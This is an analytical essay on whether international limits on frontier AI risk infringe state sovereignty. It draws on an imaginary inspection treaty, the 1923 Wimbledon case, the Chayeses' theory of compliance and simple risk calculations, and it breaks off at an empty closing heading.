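# Reciprocity and regime membership as replies to the sovereignty objection against shared limits on AI risk

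## The sovereignty objection and what "sovereignty" means in it

The sovereignty objection is the claim that a state loses something it is entitled to keep when an international agreement fixes how much risk from artificial intelligence (AI) the state may run. Governments raise it against proposals for shared limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose systems and the training runs that produce them. Supporters of such limits usually begin by arguing that the danger crosses borders. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, told the UN Security Council on September 23, 2026 that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

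Days before that meeting, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Neither the United States nor China signed it. According to The Tribune's opinion piece *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), the signatories want mandatory testing of frontier systems and common standards. They also want the UN to consider a body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that could set standards and verify compliance.

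### An imaginary treaty

The call leaves most details open, and a real draft would bring in many side issues. A simple imaginary agreement, the Ceiling Treaty, makes the objection easier to examine. It has four terms:

- Each party accepts a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 on the chance, in any year, that AI development on its territory causes a catastrophe anywhere in the world. Only a unanimous vote of the parties can change the ceiling.
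- Each party admits inspectors from a joint inspectorate, who examine training runs in its data centers and estimate the risk.
- If the inspectors' estimate exceeds the ceiling, the party's government must halt the training until the estimate falls below it.
- A party may withdraw on one year's notice.

The numbers are invented. Nobody can currently calculate such a chance with any precision, so the inspectors' estimate would rely a good deal on judgment.

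### The objection in premises

Against this treaty the objection runs as follows:

1. A state is entitled to decide what risks its own people run.
2. The Ceiling Treaty moves that decision abroad.
3. So the treaty takes from the state something it is entitled to keep.

Much ordinary practice supports the premise about entitlement. States set their own speed limits and license their own reactors, and they choose quite different levels of safety without being thought to overstep. How much danger to accept in return for new medicines, growth or military strength is partly a question of values, which no expert can answer on a population's behalf.

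The premise that shared limits move the decision abroad is also stronger here than it would be for most treaties. An inspector estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe has to weigh uncertain evidence, whereas one looking for a banned chemical either finds it or does not. Whoever weighs that evidence makes much of the decision, even if every party freely agreed to the numerical limit in the treaty.

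The US government has taken roughly this line for at least a year. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy rejected global governance of AI in favor of a system based on national independence and sovereignty, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he argued that AI governance has to serve the needs of particular people and so "must be local". He also warned against international efforts that are either purely symbolic or "a sacrifice of national self-determination".

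Russia has raised the objection as well as the United States. Russia's deputy representative told the Security Council that states should decide on controls over AI at the national level, according to 尚 and 谭's report for the Xinhua news agency, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). At the same meeting, China's representative, Fu Cong, called for a global system of governance based on consensus and suggested that certain large powers were resisting in order to keep their technological lead, according to CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. He may be right about the motive, but the objection could still be sound.

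(Kratsios also speaks of "AI sovereignty" in a separate sense, a country's ownership and use of good AI technology within its own borders. That is a question about chips, data and suppliers. A state could have all of these or none of them under the Ceiling Treaty, so this sense can be set aside.)

Two versions of the objection deserve the most attention, because each adds a reason why this particular decision should stay at home.

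In the democratic version, the entitlement belongs to the voters. News' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026) quotes Kratsios telling the Security Council that the American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on their behalf, and that other countries should do the same for their own people. Suppose one government ratifies the Ceiling Treaty, and voters at the next election replace it with one that promised to accept more risk for the sake of faster medical research. The new government cannot raise the ceiling unless every other party agrees. It can leave, but it would give up the parts of the treaty its voters like along with the part they dislike.

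Henry Cabot Lodge, the US Senate majority leader, made much the same complaint about the League of Nations in a 1919 public debate in Boston, which Stewart Patrick recounts in *The Sovereignty Wars* (Brookings). Lodge did not oppose every league, but he objected that this one had no provision for withdrawal and that the United States, once outvoted, would have no recourse except to break a treaty it wished to maintain. He told his listeners that they would be exchanging their own government for one "of, for, and by other people". The Ceiling Treaty's exit clause answers part of this objection, but a country would still have to leave the whole treaty to escape one decision.

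Patrick thinks most fears of this kind are overblown, at least for the United States, but he concedes two lasting problems with international bodies. A state that delegates a task to an organization may find it hard to keep the organization to its mandate, and a state that pools decisions with others dilutes its own say. The Ceiling Treaty has both problems, the first in its inspectorate and the second in its unanimity rule.

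In the security version of the objection, a government has a duty to protect its people and therefore may not make their survival depend on another state's promise. Most treaties can tolerate some cheating because the injured party finds out and retaliates. With AI, it might not get that chance. If a rival secretly trained above the ceiling and gained a decisive military advantage, the honest party could have lost before it discovered the cheating.

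*US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that President Trump has repeatedly warned that global governance could hold the United States back in its race with China. On November 19, 2026, he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation". According to CNews, some American advocates of faster development go further and call defeat in that race an existential danger, because the country might lose its place as a superpower. That loss would be serious, but it is not the same as ceasing to exist, and the security version of the objection has its full force only where survival is at stake.

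The two versions of the objection need different remedies. Inspection that never missed a training run would remove much of the security worry. It would not help a voter who objects to foreigners holding the decision, and might well strengthen that objection, because it would require more inspectors with deeper access.

### Four things a state might lose

The premise about entitlement depends on what "decide" means, and people who talk about sovereignty use the word in several senses. Patrick distinguishes three of them. Authority is a state's right to make the final decision on matters within its territory. Autonomy is its freedom to act as it chooses. Influence is its power to bring about the outcomes it wants. He draws them as the corners of a triangle because gaining more of one often means losing some of another.

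His triangle has no corner for a state's bare legal status. Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, supplies it. Krasner distinguishes four uses of the word:

- international legal sovereignty, the mutual recognition of legally independent states
- "Vattelian" sovereignty, named after an eighteenth-century jurist, which is the exclusion of outside authority from a state's territory
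- domestic sovereignty, the structure and effectiveness of government at home
- interdependence sovereignty, the ability to control what crosses the border

In what follows, "legal sovereignty" means international legal sovereignty, a state's status as a legally independent member of the international system, not subject to another state's law. Vattelian sovereignty is close to authority in the sense given above, but Krasner often calls it "autonomy", which regularly causes confusion. He describes sovereignty as a basket of goods that need not go together, and the Ceiling Treaty supports this view.

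Treaties leave a state's legal sovereignty intact. In the master's thesis *Sovereignty, Autonomy, and International Environmental Interdependence*, Krueger (1992) counts a state as sovereign if its constitution is not part of a larger constitutional arrangement. By that test France is sovereign and California is not, and signing a treaty changes neither fact. Krueger concludes that agreements such as the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, reduce states' autonomy but not their sovereignty.

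This is right about status, but a state can evidently keep its status and lose most of what its citizens care about. Krasner points out that the states of eastern Europe kept their international legal sovereignty during the Cold War while the Soviet Union deeply penetrated their domestic structures. Someone who raises the sovereignty objection probably has in mind one of the things a state can lose this way, and no definition of "sovereignty" can show that those things are not worth keeping.

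Authority is the difficult case. Under the Ceiling Treaty, a party's own government orders the halt under its own law, and no foreign official can switch off a data center. But the government must order the halt whenever the inspectors' estimate exceeds the ceiling, and it has no right to substitute its own estimate, so the inspectors have the final judgment on that one matter.

Patrick reassures his American readers that such bargains are rare, and that states more often trade autonomy for influence. His examples are the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the United States forgoes a whole class of weapons, and the IAEA, whose members accept certain nuclear standards and the decisions of its board. The Ceiling Treaty leaves more to the judgment of an outside body than a ban on a class of weapons does, so his reassurance applies only partly. A treaty that only required each party to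 make and publish its own estimate would take less authority from its parties, but would presumably restrain them less too.

The treaty reduces its parties' autonomy, and both sides of the argument can accept this. A party that would have gone ahead with a training run carrying a 1 percent chance of catastrophe is no longer allowed to, because the purpose of the treaty is to prevent such runs.

Shared limits may increase a state's influence over the dangers its people face. Suppose only two states, A and B, have frontier AI, and each independently runs a 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe that would strike both. The people of A then face a yearly risk of 1 − 0.99², or about 2 percent. If A stops all its AI development and B carries on, A's people still face a 1 percent risk, which A can do nothing within its own borders to reduce. If both keep to the Ceiling Treaty, A gives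 up some freedom, but the risk to its people falls to about 0.02 percent, roughly a hundredth of what it was.

The gain depends on B's compliance. If B signs and then cheats, the 1 percent risk from B returns, and A's people are no better off than if A had stopped alone. States also want influence over outcomes other than risk. If A was ahead of B, a common ceiling may narrow its lead and so reduce its power to get its way with B on other matters.

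So the objection depends on what "decide" means. If it means having authority, the objection identifies a real loss, but one that is confined to one subject and depends on how the drafters set up the inspectorate. If the state is entitled to autonomy, the argument implies that every treaty wrongs its parties, since every treaty restricts what they may do, and few people believe that. If the state is entitled to actual control over the risks its people run, it seems doubtful that the treaty moves the decision abroad, because B's laboratories were already making half of it.

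### Regimes and the prisoner's dilemma

The Ceiling Treaty, its inspectorate and its procedures for voting and withdrawal would together form a regime, meaning the agreed rules, procedures and bodies through which states manage one field. The ozone treaties and the IAEA's nuclear safeguards are examples. The states bound by a treaty are its parties, and all others are non-parties. Non-parties matter a great deal for a treaty like this one because they benefit from the lower risk that the parties' restraint brings, while remaining free to train whatever they like.

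In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, the standard model of this temptation is the prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Here, A and B defect by racing ahead and cooperate by restraining themselves. Each cell of the table gives A's result and then B's. The numbers only rank the results, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

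| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. A promise alone does not help, because each would do better to break it and no court above the two states could compel them to keep it.

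Frontier AI may not have these payoffs. A government that took the danger of its own training runs seriously enough might prefer joint restraint even to racing alone. The 3 and the 4 would then swap, and each side would prefer to hold back as long as it could trust the other to do the same.

Several replies to the objection build on these distinctions. One is that a state exercises its sovereignty when it binds itself, as the Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Wimbledon* case of 1923. Another is the thesis of the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes that sovereignty today consists largely in good standing within international regimes. A third is that mutual restraint gives each state more control over its fate than free action does. Conditional commitments, which bind a state only while specified other states also hold back, and trade measures against non-parties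 are meant to make these replies work in practice. The worry about relative gains applies to all of them: a state may refuse a deal that benefits it because the deal benefits its rival more.

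## Consent and membership as forms of sovereignty

A state that may decide matters for itself may presumably also decide to make a promise. Lawyers have answered the sovereignty objection this way for about a century, usually citing the 1923 S.S. Wimbledon ruling, which concerned a ship carrying munitions to Poland.

### The *Wimbledon* case

In March 1921 the S.S. *Wimbledon*, an English steamship chartered by a French company, was carrying 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores from Salonica to the Polish naval base at Danzig. On the 21st it reached the Kiel Canal, which crosses northern Germany from the North Sea to the Baltic, and the director of canal traffic refused to let it in. Germany, as a neutral, had banned the transit of arms to Poland and Soviet Russia, whose peace treaty had been signed three days earlier but was not yet in force. The ship waited eleven days while diplomats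 argued, then took the route through the Danish straits.

Article 380 of the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the Kiel Canal "free and open" to the ships of all nations at peace with it. Britain, France, Italy and Japan sued Germany after it refused passage to the S.S. Wimbledon. The Permanent Court of International Justice's judgment in the *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923) is still the standard authority for the view that a state does not give up its sovereignty by signing a treaty.

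Germany argued that any limit on a state's control of its own territory is exceptional, so judges must read it as narrowly as possible. It also argued that a neutral state's right to keep arms from passing to a country at war is an essential part of sovereignty, which Germany could not, and did not, give up in advance.

The judges agreed that there is good reason to read a clause limiting sovereignty narrowly when its meaning is doubtful, but they found nothing doubtful in Article 380. It already made an exception for the ships of Germany's enemies, and the drafters would have added one for neutrality if they had wanted it. On the other plea, the Court declined to see "an abandonment of its sovereignty" in any treaty by which a state undertakes to do or refrain from something. The judges conceded that such a treaty restricts how the state exercises its rights, but held that "the right of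 entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". The Court ordered Germany to pay 140,749 francs and 35 centimes, with interest at 6 percent.

Klabbers's *Clinching the Concept of Sovereignty* (1998) argues that a ruling of this kind was imminent. He uses the term "sovereignty dilemma" for the apparent tension between making international rules and leaving states sovereign. The Court had already met this dilemma in an opinion on nationality decrees and in two requests about the International Labour Organization, and sooner or later it had to address the principle. It could not plausibly avoid doing so in this dispute by finding that circumstances had changed so much since Versailles that the promise had lapsed. Klabbers notes that Germany itself had first made the argument the judges settled on. He says the Court circumvented the tension, which seems the right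 word, because the judges explained where the restriction on Germany came from without loosening it.

### What consent does not settle

A state that ratified the Ceiling Treaty would be using a power that only sovereign states have. California, for example, could not sign it. The *Wimbledon* ruling is therefore a complete answer to the claim that signing would end a country's independence.

Most people who raise the sovereignty objection make a weaker claim than that. Perez (1996), in *Who Killed Sovereignty?*, reviews a book in which the political scientists Michael Ross Fowler and Julie Marie Bunck distinguish two theories. On the "chunk" theory, a state has either full sovereignty or none, and making a treaty is one way of exercising it. On the "basket" theory, sovereignty is a collection of rights, and a state can give up some and keep the rest. Fowler and Bunck quote the lawyer Hans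 Blix, who later ran the IAEA, in support of both. In a 1970 book, Blix called a voluntary treaty obligation an expression of sovereignty rather than a limitation on it. Within a page or so, he also acknowledged that such obligations reduce a state's freedom of action and so "nibble at the sovereignty". These remarks are consistent if the first is about legal sovereignty and the second about autonomy.

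A state can also consent to a large loss of authority. Krasner gives the example of Greece, which borrowed heavily abroad in the nineteenth century and whose finances collapsed in 1897 after a disastrous war with Turkey. To obtain new loans, it accepted a control commission with one member from each major power. The commission took absolute control of the revenues needed for the foreign debt and the war indemnity, including the customs receipts of Piraeus and the state monopolies on salt, matches and cigarette paper. Greece remained legally independent throughout, but one member of its parliament argued that the commission suspended the country's independence. He had a point about authority, since the Greek government no longer controlled those revenues.

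The ruling is even less useful against the democratic version of the objection. Germany issued its neutrality orders in July 1920, a year after it signed the Treaty of Versailles, and the Court held that no single state's order could prevail over the treaty. The voter is objecting to exactly this power of an earlier treaty to override a later national decision. The Ceiling Treaty at least allows withdrawal, while Article 380 opened the canal in perpetuity.

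Three of the twelve judges dissented, including Walther Schücking, Germany's national judge. In *Opinion dissidente de M. Schücking*, he treated the right of passage as a servitude, a burden that one state's territory bears for the benefit of others. He argued that those who enjoy a servitude must respect the vital interests of the state that bears it, and must sometimes suspend their right. Germany had a vital interest in staying strictly neutral toward a war next to its frontier. Trains carrying munitions east had already set off disturbances in Giessen, Marburg and Untertürkheim, and workers' organizations had resolved to stop such transports by force. Schücking also argued that Germany still owed Russia the duties of a neutral, because Russia was not a party to Versailles and no treaty can validly oblige a state to wrong an outsider.

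His argument from vital interests is an early form of the security version of the objection. If every party to the Ceiling Treaty could suspend a halt whenever it judged its vital interests to be at stake, each would know that the others could do the same, and the promise would give little assurance in the very situation it was made for. Under the majority's approach, states that want an exception for emergencies have to write it into the text, where the other parties can see it and bargain over it.

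Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles in June 1919 under an Allied threat to resume the war, so its signature is an odd example of a state exercising its right to enter into engagements. Schücking did not argue that this coercion made the treaty void, though it looks like the harder test of the principle. Krasner holds that legal sovereignty is consistent with any agreement as long as nobody coerces the state, and he names Versailles among the peace treaties that broke the model of the sovereign state. By his standard, the judges' principle was sound but fit this case badly, because Germany had been coerced.

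Krasner's wider scheme helps classify the Ceiling Treaty. He sorts the ways outsiders come to share in governing a state by whether the arrangement leaves any state worse off and whether one side's conduct depends on the other's.

| | Conduct depends on what the other side does | Conduct does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| **No state ends up worse off** | Contract (a loan with foreign control of revenues) | Convention (a human rights treaty) |
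| **At least one state ends up worse off** | Coercion (giving way to a credible threat) | Imposition (communist governments in the Soviet satellites) |

Versailles belongs somewhere in the bottom row. The Ceiling Treaty would be a contract if its parties were really free to refuse. Economic pressure on reluctant states makes that less clear, as the discussion of trade measures explains further. Krasner adds that a contract infringes a state's domestic autonomy, in his sense, only if it gives outsiders some influence over domestic institutions or personnel, which a promise to change a policy does not do. A bare numerical ceiling would therefore not infringe domestic autonomy, but the joint inspectorate probably would.

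A state's free consent to a treaty shows that the treaty leaves its legal sovereignty intact and that holding it to its word does not wrong it. It does not show that consenting is wise. A government can reply that it would rather keep its right to make promises and not use it here.

### Sovereignty as good standing

Abram Chayes, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former undersecretary of the Air Force, tried to answer that reply. Their 1995 book argues that being sovereign now consists mostly of accepting common rules. In the sentence Perez quotes, they define sovereignty today as "membership in reasonably good standing" in the regimes that form "the substance of international life", rather than as a state's freedom to act alone.

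Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. States can no longer secure much of what they want, from open trade to a limit on the spread of nuclear weapons, except through regimes.
2. A state has a say in a regime, and a secure claim to its benefits, only as a member in reasonably good standing.
3. Good standing requires an acceptable level of compliance with the rules, and a readiness to justify any lapse.
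4. So a state that accepts common rules and largely keeps them is maintaining its sovereignty, and one that refuses them is giving much of it up.

The third step rests on a theory of why states keep their promises. According to one review of *The New Sovereignty*, the Chayeses find that states generally tend to comply because of efficiency, national interest and the norms of the regime. When states fall short, the cause is usually vague treaty language, a lack of means to carry out what they promised, or the delay between promising and performing, and only rarely deliberate cheating. Punishment therefore mostly fails to address these causes. The Chayeses also argue that few treaties give anyone the authority to impose sanctions, and that where this authority exists, states rarely use it or achieve much with it. Sanctions also burden the states that impose them and usually need a great power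 to lead, so regimes apply them unevenly and lose legitimacy.

The Chayeses would rely on talk instead, backed by information. Members report on their actions, the organization reviews the reports, and a state that has fallen short must explain itself to the other parties and to the public. Openness also deters some breaches, because a state that expects others to discover a breach expects to gain less from it, whether or not sanctions follow (the Chayeses, quoted in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996, *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*). Shame matters too. Richard Smith, who led the American team in the ozone negotiations, told the Chayeses that going back on an earlier US commitment about aid to poorer countries was the hardest thing he had ever had to do. Perez accepts the story but doubts that shame works so strongly on diplomats from every culture, or on the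 politicians who instruct them.

The Chayeses use "sovereignty" to mean good standing in a regime, which gives a country influence, whereas the sovereignty objection is mostly about authority. Another reviewer of *The New Sovereignty* complains that the book offers no theory of sovereignty at all, only one of "international behavior modification". That is a little unfair, but the book does change the word's meaning. Applied to AI, its argument shows what a country would get in return for losing the final decision on training runs, but not that the country would lose nothing.

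Perez objects more sharply to the Chayeses' proposal that international organizations "shield" the responsible agencies in each country from control by their own foreign-policy leadership, so that experts at home and abroad can work together on compliance. Perez calls these experts new Platonic guardians, after the philosopher-rulers of the *Republic*, and sees no place for ordinary voters in the scheme. If the Ceiling Treaty worked this way, a national AI safety agency would be closer to the joint inspectorate than to the government that pays for it. Some supporters of the treaty might welcome that, but Lodge would have seen it as confirming his fears.

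Perez also thinks that good standing is a poor guide when members disagree about what a regime is for. Some members of the whaling convention supported a ban on hunting to save the stocks for later hunting, while others thought commercial whaling was wrong in itself. An AI regime could easily divide the same way, between governments that want a ceiling so that development can continue safely and governments that would prefer it to stop.

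### Shallow treaties

The theory's best-supported claim is that states mostly comply. Downs and colleagues do not dispute the evidence but argue that it proves much less than it seems to, and they use a story about school orchestras to explain why.

A high rate of treaty compliance may mean only that the promises were easy to keep, because states choose their treaties and seldom spend years negotiating promises that they expect to break. The same problem would arise if a school board member compared concerts in a district that had cut most of its orchestra rehearsals with concerts in a district that had cut none. If she heard few mistakes in either, she might conclude that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras with less practice may have switched to easier pieces.

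To allow for this, the three authors measure a treaty's depth, by which they mean how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties offer larger rewards for cheating and so need heavier punishment. A simplified version of their model shows how this works. Suppose that a party gains *g*, once, by cheating, and that the others then suspend the treaty for *T* periods, which costs the cheat *b* in each. If it values each period at 95 percent of the one before, the suspension deters it only when

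*g* ≤ *b*(0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^*T*).

The sum in brackets is about 1.85 for two periods, and it stays below 19 however long the suspension lasts. If a state can gain more than this limit allows by cheating once, the threat of suspension alone cannot sustain the treaty. Downs and colleagues give an example in which two states begin with tariffs of 100 percent. A two-period punishment is enough to support a 5 percent cut, but even endless punishment supports no cut deeper than about 37 percent.

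The examples fit the model fairly well. SALT II, an arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, had no provisions for punishment and allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. A plan to clean up the Mediterranean won general agreement by removing every meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution then increased.

The most useful case is oil pollution from tankers, because supporters of the Chayeses' managerial approach had claimed it as a success. From 1954 to 1978 the rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal amount. New rules then required separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Inspectors could see the tanks, which appealed to the managerial school. But port authorities could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its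 operator about $20,000 a day.

Three other arms agreements are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. The INF treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the CFE treaty on conventional forces in Europe and the START treaty on strategic weapons all made deep cuts without any mechanism for punishing violations. The three authors accept this, but suggest that the cuts look deep only by comparison with a Soviet system that no longer exists. That explanation is weak at least for the INF treaty, which the Soviet Union signed in 1987, four years before it dissolved. Deep cooperation without formal punishment therefore seems possible when a government's own aims change, though such cooperation is much harder to arrange deliberately.

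The Ceiling Treaty would be a deep agreement for any state near the frontier, since it might require the state to halt the training run its government most wanted to finish. The good record of ordinary treaties is therefore weak evidence of how well states would keep this one. It might be better evidence for a version with a ceiling of 1 in 10, which every state could meet without changing what it does.

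Krasner also casts doubt on the link between standing and conduct. He argues that rulers profess the norms of the international system but break them when power or interest gives them reason to, which he calls "organized hypocrisy". By September 1987 the Soviet Union had ratified 14 of the 22 existing United Nations human rights instruments, East Germany 16, and the United States six. Yet the Soviet bloc was not a model member of the human rights regime. Ratification had little practical consequence because hardly anyone checked whether states complied.

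But Krasner's argument also counts against the sovereignty objection. Rulers readily break the norm against interfering in other states, and every major peace settlement since 1648 has compromised it in some way. Krasner finds no period when states were left to decide everything within their borders. People who want sovereignty respected as it used to be are therefore asking for something that most states have never had.

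### What leaving has cost

If sovereignty consisted largely in good standing, states that gave it up should suffer for it. A few exits provide some evidence, though each coincided with other events.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985 but delayed its inspection agreement with the IAEA until 1992. When the agency asked to inspect two suspect sites, North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the notice hours before it took effect. The Chayeses counted this as evidence for their thesis, since even the "hermit state" could not completely resist the pressure. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, the United States agreed to arrange for North Korea to receive nuclear power plants of about 2,000 megawatts, of a type less useful for making bombs, and other energy in the meantime. North Korea would freeze its existing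 reactors and eventually dismantle them. It would receive the key nuclear components only after fully accounting for its past activities to the IAEA. Perez sees both socialization and a contest of power in this agreement. The threat to leave also appears to have won North Korea a better offer than quiet membership had.

The agreement broke down in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, this time for good, and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council has had sanctions on it ever since, a heavy burden for an already poor country. But the government has survived and has the weapons it wanted. Its rulers evidently placed some value on the country's standing, but less than they placed on the bomb.

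Greece is a milder example. Krasner mentions that its military government withdrew from the Council of Europe, under threat of expulsion, after the European Human Rights Commission found that it had violated human rights. The officers stayed in power for several more years, and Greece rejoined in 1974 after they fell. Losing its standing in Europe did not by itself bring down the regime.

The United States is the most important case, because no AI agreement would achieve much without it. On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Paris Agreement on climate change. Both withdrawals took effect in January 2026, and that month he also ordered withdrawal from 66 other international bodies. The clearest loss so far is influence within those bodies. For instance, the United States can no longer vote in the WHO's assembly. The Security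 Council cannot sanction the United States as it did North Korea, because the United States is still a permanent member and can veto any sanctions.

Much of the immediate harm fell on the organizations. The WHO lost its largest funder and had to cut its budget and staff. A country of this size also seems able to regain its standing after leaving. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, in 1984 and again in 2018, and the other members took it back both times, in 2003 and 2023. In July 2025 it announced that it would leave a third time.

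Withdrawal may still do harm that is slower to appear. American officials might hear about an outbreak late, or have less leverage in some unrelated negotiation, but such effects would take years to show and would be hard to trace to any one withdrawal. Withdrawal could also make a state's promises less valuable. The right to enter into engagements is valuable to a state because other states will give something for its promise, and they will presumably give less if they expect the next president to cancel it. This connects the Chayeses' reply to the one from the *Wimbledon* case. I would not put much weight on this argument without evidence from actual negotiations, but a Chinese official asked to accept the Ceiling Treaty could reasonably raise it.

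Great powers can also assemble a new regime when they dislike an existing one, an option smaller states lack. The United States stayed out of the League of Nations after the debate that Patrick recounts in his Brookings chapter. Within two years of the Senate's final vote, it had held its own conference in Washington and agreed limits on battleships with Britain, Japan and others. It still needed those states' cooperation, so the Chayeses' first step holds even for a great power. Their second step is weaker, because a state that can assemble a new regime depends much less on its standing in either the old one or the new one.

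### Membership in an AI regime

No regime yet limits frontier AI, so no state can be in good or bad standing with one. The Chayeses' argument can explain why a state would stay in the Ceiling Treaty and mostly comply once it was running, but it gives the founders less reason to create the treaty.

The value of membership would depend on the benefits the founders attached to it. Parties to the Ceiling Treaty would vote on any change to the ceiling, and they could also help choose the inspectors and receive early warning of accidents in other countries' laboratories. The Chayeses' thesis best fits states with no frontier laboratories. Membership would be nearly all gain for them, because they have few training runs to give up and currently have no say over a risk that others impose on them.

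The United States and China would give up much more, and either could do without most of these benefits. The exception is the inspectors' findings about the other's training runs, which neither can reliably get by itself. If only members received those findings, and a member lost access when it shut inspectors out of its own data centers, even these two countries would have a reason to stay in good standing. The tanker rules worked similarly, since a ship without its certificate could not count on using the ports.

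The Chayeses' preference for discussion over punishment would suit some disputes under the treaty well. Suppose that inspectors put the risk from a party's training at 1 in 8,000 a year, and its own scientists put it at 1 in 12,000. They would disagree about whether the training exceeded the ceiling of 1 in 10,000. Such a dispute could arise without anyone cheating, and exchanging evidence might well bring the estimates together. But a party that trained a dangerous system in a hidden data center would already have decided that its standing was worth less than the lead it hoped to gain, and the other parties would need something stronger than a request for an explanation.

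## Mutual restraint as a gain in control

To persuade states to found an AI regime in the first place, supporters of shared limits usually offer an argument about influence. They claim that two rivals who limit themselves together can each gain more control over their own fate than either had while free to do as it liked. The argument has four premises:

1. An AI catastrophe that starts in a rival state can harm your own people.
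2. You do not control how much risk the rival runs.
3. The rival will accept a limit only if you accept one too.
4. The influence you gain over your people's fate is worth more than the autonomy you give up.

If all four premises are true, a state that refuses the limit to keep control of its own fate ends up with less control. Most of the dispute is about the last premise and the size of the danger in the first.

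### A worked example

Suppose again that A and B are the only states with frontier AI, and that each has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that would ruin both over the next ten years. These numbers are invented, and are large to make the differences easy to see. The two chances are independent, so an accident in one state doesn't change the chance of an accident in the other. If A's chance is *a* and B's is *b*, the people of each state face a total risk of 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

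| | A's own risk | B's own risk | Total risk to A's people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither holds back | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| A alone cuts to 2% | 2% | 10% | 11.8% |
| A alone stops completely | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Both keep to 2% | 2% | 2% | about 4% |

The joint limit reduces A's autonomy, because its government could previously approve a program with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and now may approve only programs at or below 2 percent. But A gains influence over the danger. Before the treaty, nothing A did within its own borders could bring the total risk below 10 percent. With the treaty, the total is about 4 percent, and A could lower it to 2 percent by stopping its own development. Whether A also loses authority depends on who measures whether its programs meet the 2 percent limit, as it did with the Ceiling Treaty's inspectors.

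The treaty gives A some control over B's conduct as well as making A safer. A critic might reply that A has gained only safety, and the two do differ. If B had cut its risk for its own reasons, A's people would be just as safe, but A would have no more power over B than before. Under the treaty, B's restraint depends on A's, so A gains power over B's conduct. In exchange, A gives B the same power over A's conduct.

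Whether the exchange is worth making depends on what A gets from the riskier program. Suppose A's government would accept up to *s* percentage points of extra catastrophe risk for the faster growth, better medicines and military strength that the program brings. If A alone cut its risk to 2 percent, the total risk would fall by 7.2 points, from 19 to 11.8. If both states made the cut, it would fall by about 15 points. If *s* is below 7.2, A should make the cut whatever B does, so it needs no treaty. If *s* is between 7.2 and 15, A should refuse to cut alone but agree to cut jointly. If *s* is above 15, A should refuse both.

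For most of that middle range, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. Once B has cut its risk to 2 percent, A would add only about 7.8 points to the danger it faces by letting its own risk return to 10 percent. If *s* is higher than that, A is better off cheating, even though it prefers the treaty to no treaty.

### Gaining by binding oneself

A state can gain power by giving up options. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. One of his examples is a corporation's legal "right" to be sued. A firm that no one could sue would find it hard to borrow money, because lenders would have no reason to trust its promise to repay. In the same way, state A can obtain state B's restraint only if A can credibly promise its own.

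Hathaway (2008), in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, gives the example of two states that fix their border by treaty. Neither then needs to keep a large force nearby, and people on both sides can put up buildings without fearing that the other state will seize them. They would get none of these benefits if each government could move the border whenever its preferences changed.

The philosopher Jon Elster studied a different kind of self-binding, which Hathaway also discusses. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. The ropes protected him from his own later weakness but did not change any opponent's behavior. A government might want an AI treaty partly for similar protection, if it expected to approve something reckless while panicking about its rival. But Ulysses bound only himself, and Elster later came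 to think that constitutions more often bind other people than the people who write them. Treaties likewise bind later governments and voters.

Supporters also describe such a treaty as a "sovereignty bargain". Litfin (1997) used the phrase in *Sovereignty in World Ecopolitics*, a review of how environmental agreements had affected states. She writes that in the 1970s people commonly assumed these agreements would together undermine sovereignty. Litfin divides sovereignty into authority, control and legitimacy, and argues that states had gained in some of these and lost in others.

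The idea is older than the phrase and appears in the 1919 debate that Patrick describes in his Brookings chapter. Lodge said he could not see how to preserve a fence by taking it down. The fence was the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy of keeping outside powers from meddling in the Americas. His opponent, the Harvard president A. Lawrence Lowell, agreed that this mattered if the aim was to preserve the fence, but said that if the aim was to protect the fruit inside, a fence around two orchards would work just as well. Lowell's reply holds for influence, since the fruit is the outcome people want, but not for authority, because the owner of the first orchard must now agree with a neighbor about where the fence goes. Supporters who present the treaty as a pure gain in sovereignty leave out this loss of authority.

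### What belongs to a state alone

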